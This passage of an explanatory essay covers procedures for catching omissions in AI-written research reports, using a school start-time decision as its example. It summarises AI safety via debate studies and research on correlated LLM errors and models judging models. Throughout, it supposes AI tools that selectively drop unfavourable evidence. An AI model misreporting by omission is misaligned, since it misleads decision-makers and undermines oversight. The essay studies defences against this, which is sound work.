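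When a public search can answer the question, the main obstacle to checking completeness is therefore probably now the lack of a second system that people have good reason to trust and that errs differently from the first, rather than the time and effort required. Time and effort still matter when no AI tool can reach the evidence, because somebody has to telephone the bus company, and that takes as long as it did before.

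## Procedures that make omissions easier to find

One way to get a second searcher who makes different mistakes from the first is to appoint one who wants the opposite result. Suppose the company that sells scheduling software argues for the later school start and the local bus company argues against it, each with its own AI tool. Both submit a report a week before the committee meets, and each may then add anything the other's report left out. Each company gains by exposing the other's omissions, so neither has to be fair.

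### Opposing advocates

One missing study is enough to show that a report is incomplete, so most of the work falls on whoever looks for that study. The bus company does the 37 hours of screening and reading, and the committee spends fifteen minutes checking each study the company submits. Even if the company submitted all twelve unfavourable findings, a committee member could check them in three hours without having to trust the company.

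Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when this kind of competition brings out all the relevant information, given that the parties can prove what they disclose. A decision-maker may not need competition if she reasons well about motives and knows a lot about the subject and what each party wants, because she can then draw the right conclusion from one party's silence, as in the unravelling argument. If she lacks that skill or knowledge, competition is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even remove her need for either when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

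Suppose the number game has a second sender, who also sees the number but earns more the lower the guess is. The receiver is naive and guesses 3 whenever nobody shows her anything. If the number is 1 or 2, the second sender shows it. If it is 4 or 5, the first sender does. If it is 3, she guesses correctly even if nobody shows it, so she gets the number right every time without suspecting anybody.

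The school decision may not meet these conditions. Each side must be free to present all the evidence it has, but two tools limited to six findings each could not do that. There may also be facts that neither side wants known. Suppose the best option is to re-time two bus routes and keep the present school hours. Neither company would earn anything from that option, so neither would look for evidence supporting it or mention any it came across.

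Unequal skill at finding evidence can mislead a committee as much as a missing advocate. Suppose the software company's tool finds 90% of the eight favourable findings, which is about seven, and the bus company's cheaper tool finds 40% of the twelve unfavourable ones, which is about five. Two favourable findings are left after the rest cancel out, so a member who trusts both reports puts the chance that the policy works at 69% (odds of 1.5² to 1). Given all twenty findings, the chance is 16%. The committee may also be more confident than it was with one report, because both sides have been heard and every citation is accurate.

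### Debates between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar arrangement for supervising AI. Two AI systems take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks the winner. The proposal relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let a judge supervise systems that know more than she does. For omissions, the hope is that each debater will quote what the other left out.

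In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested the idea with human debaters. The debaters had read a long passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the passage and saw only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. The single expert resembles the committee's tool because he alone selects which parts of the text the judge sees.

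In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year and found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with judging alone, debate helped most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results on other tasks were mixed.

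These results are good evidence that an opponent can bring out material that both sides already hold. In the reading experiments, all the evidence was in one text, both debaters had the whole text, and one answer was correct. The two companies would have to search for their evidence first. If both tools search the same index of published research, neither will find a contract in the district's filing cabinets, so the bus company's failure to produce one will mean very little.

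### When an opponent only casts doubt

An opponent can also attack a report without producing any missing evidence, by suggesting that its author is hiding something. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) modeled such attacks mathematically and found that they can make decisions worse.

In one numerical example, a plaintiff has to persuade a court that starts out undecided. One piece of evidence always exists and points to the correct verdict 70% of the time. Half the time, a second, conclusive piece also exists. Neither side can forge evidence, but a plaintiff who has found both pieces may show only the first. If the defendant shows nothing, the court can't tell whether it has seen everything.

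The defendant's lawyer may then cross-examine the plaintiff. In the model, this gives clues about whether the plaintiff withheld evidence, but never reveals the evidence itself. The lawyer designs his questions to make the plaintiff fail as often as possible, while keeping a failure just informative enough to change the court's decision. As a result, many honest plaintiffs fail too. For a given amount of searching by the two sides, the court makes as many mistakes as it would without cross-examination, but more of them favour the defendant.

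Both sides also search less. The defendant can win by attacking the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding his own, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that the defendant may discredit.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Deceitful plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
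| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then a reply | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

The last row adds redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks follow-up questions. That lawyer would expose any line of questioning that made honest plaintiffs look guilty, so the defendant's lawyer does best to ask fairer questions from the start. The result is the same as if a neutral judge had asked the questions. For comparison, a court that saw all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time.

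Even with a reply, the improvement is small and not guaranteed. When Fluet and Lanzi changed the available questions so that they more often made plaintiffs look deceitful, cross-examination with a reply led to 76.0% correct decisions, slightly fewer than no cross-examination. These figures come from chosen settings in a model with a perfectly rational court, and Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence on how cross-examination works in practice.

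This is a reason for the committee to treat a study that one side produces very differently from a warning that something is missing. If the bus company hands over a study of rising costs in another district, a member can read it. If the company's tool only flags the first report as "probably incomplete", she has nothing to read, and the AI judges described earlier were not much better than chance at detecting omissions. The committee should also let the software company reply to the study, since costs may have risen there for reasons unrelated to school hours.

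### Several reports on one question

A committee without two willing opponents can put the same neutral question to several AI systems separately. To find omissions without guessing in advance which subjects are missing, a member merges the findings from their reports into one list and marks those that appear in only one report. She can then open the source of each marked finding to judge whether its omission from the other reports matters.

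When a finding appears in no report, its absence is harder to interpret, because the systems may all have missed it for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

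Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A committee that picks the two best tools on the market may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected.

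Some of this agreement may be harmless. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and if an answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer that counts as an error. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail on the same ones. That frequency is what matters for omissions, because models can give different wrong answers to a question but can leave out a study in only one way.

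A hiring simulation in the same paper more closely resembles selecting evidence. Twenty language models rated résumés, and each of twenty simulated employers interviewed the quarter of applicants rated highest by one model picked at random. If the employers had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰), but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some employers drew the same model, and some applicants probably deserved rejection everywhere, so shared error doesn't explain all of these rejections. Still, if twenty research tools each selected a quarter of an evidence pool in this way, about a fifth of the pool would appear in none of their reports.

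Using one model to check another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

Two 2026 papers differ on how alike AI output has become. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites research that found AI models' writing was less varied than people's writing or the results of simple web searches, and that the output of different model families grew more alike. If this holds for research reports, an ordinary web search by a committee member may add more than another AI report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* studied code from contests on the data science website Kaggle, and argues that AI can standardise conventions while the underlying strategies stay varied. By the same reasoning, two reports that read alike may come from different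 searches. But the paper also found that in contests with more similar entries, scores fell further overall between the public and final rankings, so similarity can worsen results for the group as a whole.

It may be better to choose a second tool for how it differs from the first than for its rank. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave them all worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. It also describes research showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so a buyer can sometimes get variety without giving up accuracy.

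A committee could look for such differences before buying. Forethought proposes "flip tests", which change only the organisation, ideology or client attached to a position and check whether the answers change. A member might ask each tool to assess a proposal attributed to the software company, then the same proposal attributed to a teachers' union. If both tools rate the company's version higher, their agreement on the later start deserves less weight.

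### Search rules fixed in advance

Committees can also limit selective omission by deciding how to search before anyone sees the results. They would write down which databases, search terms and dates to use, which findings are eligible and how the report will summarise them. Someone outside the committee would keep a dated copy. The AI tool would then run the search and log every record found, with a reason for each exclusion. Researchers who write systematic reviews often do much of this, and register their plans in public databases such as PROSPERO.

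A member can then check any line of the log to see whether the tool followed the rules. She opens the excluded record and decides whether the stated reason applies. If 5% of the exclusions broke the rules, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Checking 60 records at a minute each takes an hour.

There is good evidence that a written plan exposes changes that readers could not detect from the finished work alone. In 2010, Jamie Kirkham, Doug Altman and Paula Williamson compared 288 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, with the plans published before them. The outcomes differed from the plan in 64 reviews, and only four of those explained why.

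Committing to a plan in advance may also change the results that researchers report. In a 2021 paper, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, whose plans journals accept before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the registered format for ideas that are less likely to be true, so the advance plan may not explain the whole difference.

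Whoever writes the rules can still slant the result. Suppose the rules admit only journal articles, which sounds like a way to ensure quality. Suppose also that seven of the eight favourable findings are in journals but only three of the twelve unfavourable ones are, because most of the costs appear in contracts and local records. A tool that follows the rules perfectly will report seven findings for the later start and three against. Taken at face value, these put the chance that the policy works at about 84%, and someone who checks every line of the log will find no errors.

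A dated plan also doesn't show what its author already knew. A vendor could try twenty sets of rules in private and register the one with the most favourable results. The committee can make this harder by writing the rules itself, or by having the two companies agree on them before either begins to search.

Repeating an AI-assisted search may give different results, because search engines change and a language model may judge the same record differently on a second run. A checker therefore needs the saved records and the log as well as the rules. Most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined did not provide saved records or logs.

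### Proofs that a closed record is complete

A register of bus contracts is a closed record, meaning that it has a definite list of entries. For this kind of evidence, cryptography can prove that the answer to a query leaves out no matching entry. Suppose the register has four contracts, sorted by how much a later start would add to the yearly cost of each, in thousands of dollars:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
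|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 12 | 27 | 45 | 80 |

The keeper of the register computes a hash of each entry, a short string that anyone can recompute from the entry but that nobody can, in practice, match with a different entry. He combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into a new hash, does the same for entries 3 and 4, then combines the two new hashes into a single hash for the whole list. This structure is a Merkle tree. He publishes the final hash before anyone asks a question.

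The committee then asks its AI tool for every contract that would cost between 30 and 60 more. The tool returns the entry for 45 and the entries on either side of it, 27 and 80. It also supplies the hash of entry 1, which the member's software uses to recompute the final hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, these three entries are in positions 2, 3 and 4. Because the list is sorted, and 27 is below the range and 80 is above it, the member can then be sure, without seeing entry 1, that no other entry is in the range.

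To hide the 45, the tool would have to present 27 and 80 as neighbours. But they are in positions 2 and 4, and any list that put them side by side would produce a different final hash. The same method can prove that nothing matches. For a range of 50 to 70, the tool only has to show that 45 and 80 are neighbours.

In a register of a million entries, about twenty hashes link each entry to the published hash, and software can check them in a fraction of a second. Checking completeness this way takes almost no work compared with rereading the register, because the keeper has already listed and sorted the entries.

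DNSSEC, a security extension to the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, already uses the sorted-list idea. A server can prove that a name doesn't exist by returning a signed record of the existing names on either side of it in the list. This weakened privacy, because outsiders could collect these records one by one until they had every name. Engineers later designed a version that sorts hashes of the names instead.

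The proof depends on the list being in order when the keeper publishes the final hash. If he had stored the entries as 45, 12, 27 and 80, 27 and 80 would be neighbours, and the tool could appear to prove that no contract lay between 30 and 60, even though 45 does. An independent auditor has to check the order once, or the committee has to trust the keeper. Everyone must also receive the same hash, because a dishonest keeper could otherwise maintain two lists.

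The guarantee covers only what is in the register, not a contract that the district never recorded, a published study of attendance or what the café owner knows about her young employees. It also works best for questions with a mechanical answer. Software can find every contract in a price range, but whether a contract is relevant to school hours is a matter of judgement. Whoever chooses the question can still slant the answer. For example, a range of 30 to 60 excludes the most expensive contract, but the proof will still confirm that the tool answered correctly for that range.

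### Penalties for half-truths

A legal penalty can discourage vendors from leaving things out. Lawmakers and judges then have to decide which omissions to punish, and US securities law makes a distinction that is useful well beyond the stock market.

The leading recent case is the US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquid fuels, including a heavy oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that regulations required companies to disclose known trends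 likely to affect their income, and that Macquarie's silence was therefore a form of fraud.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone could not support Moab's claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The rule forbids both false statements about important facts and the omission of important facts needed to keep a speaker's other statements from misleading. The Court read the second prohibition as covering half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification, while a pure omission is saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning.

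The opinion illustrates a half-truth with a seller who tells a buyer that two new roads may run near a property but does not mention a third that might cut through it. It also contrasts a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

Rule 10b-5 applies to securities, so the school committee couldn't use it against a software vendor, but the distinction helps to sort the omissions in a report. A report that cites one favourable study of attendance and leaves out three unfavourable ones resembles the seller's account of the roads. Leaving out buses is harder to classify, because it depends on what the report claims to cover. In a report called "Sleep and school hours", it would be close to a pure omission, but if the report concludes that the evidence supports a later start, the missing costs could make that conclusion misleading. The Supreme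 Court declined to define when a statement is misleading as a half-truth or what counts as a statement made.

The law can also punish pure omissions if it first specifies what a document must contain. The opinion contrasts Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statements they file when offering securities. According to Langevoort (2025), the Court has held that Rule 10b-5 requires disclosure only where an obligation already exists, such as one arising from a relationship of trust, but that a company that chooses to speak must tell the truth.

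A committee could create a similar obligation by contract. Before paying for the report, it could require the vendor to sign a statement that the report includes every finding the vendor knows of that might change the decision. This would give the committee a specific claim to test. If the committee later found from the tool's log that the tool had retrieved the bus study and dropped it, it could show that the statement was false.

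The Macquarie case shows what one rule punishes, but not whether the threat of a lawsuit makes disclosure more complete. Lawsuits are also slow, and a school district deciding whether to change its hours would act long before a court ruled. In Macquarie, the Supreme Court ruled six years after the share price fell, and it decided only a preliminary question before sending the case back to a lower court.

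A faster penalty might come through reputation. Forethought sketches a reliability tracker that would score public figures and organisations on whether their factual claims agree with primary sources, their predictions come true and they keep their promises. This tracker would score only what people had said. A version for research tools would also have to count important findings that a tool left out, as shown later by other people.

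Penalties can also have unwanted effects. If the law punishes half-truths but not silence, a vendor may be safest saying nothing about attendance. If the vendor has to disclose everything it knows, it may prefer to know less. Fluet and Lanzi point out that the freedom to withhold bad results is often part of why people are willing to pay for a search, so compulsory disclosure can reduce how much evidence people gather. If a contract covers only findings "known to the vendor", for example, a vendor can comply by never searching for bus costs.
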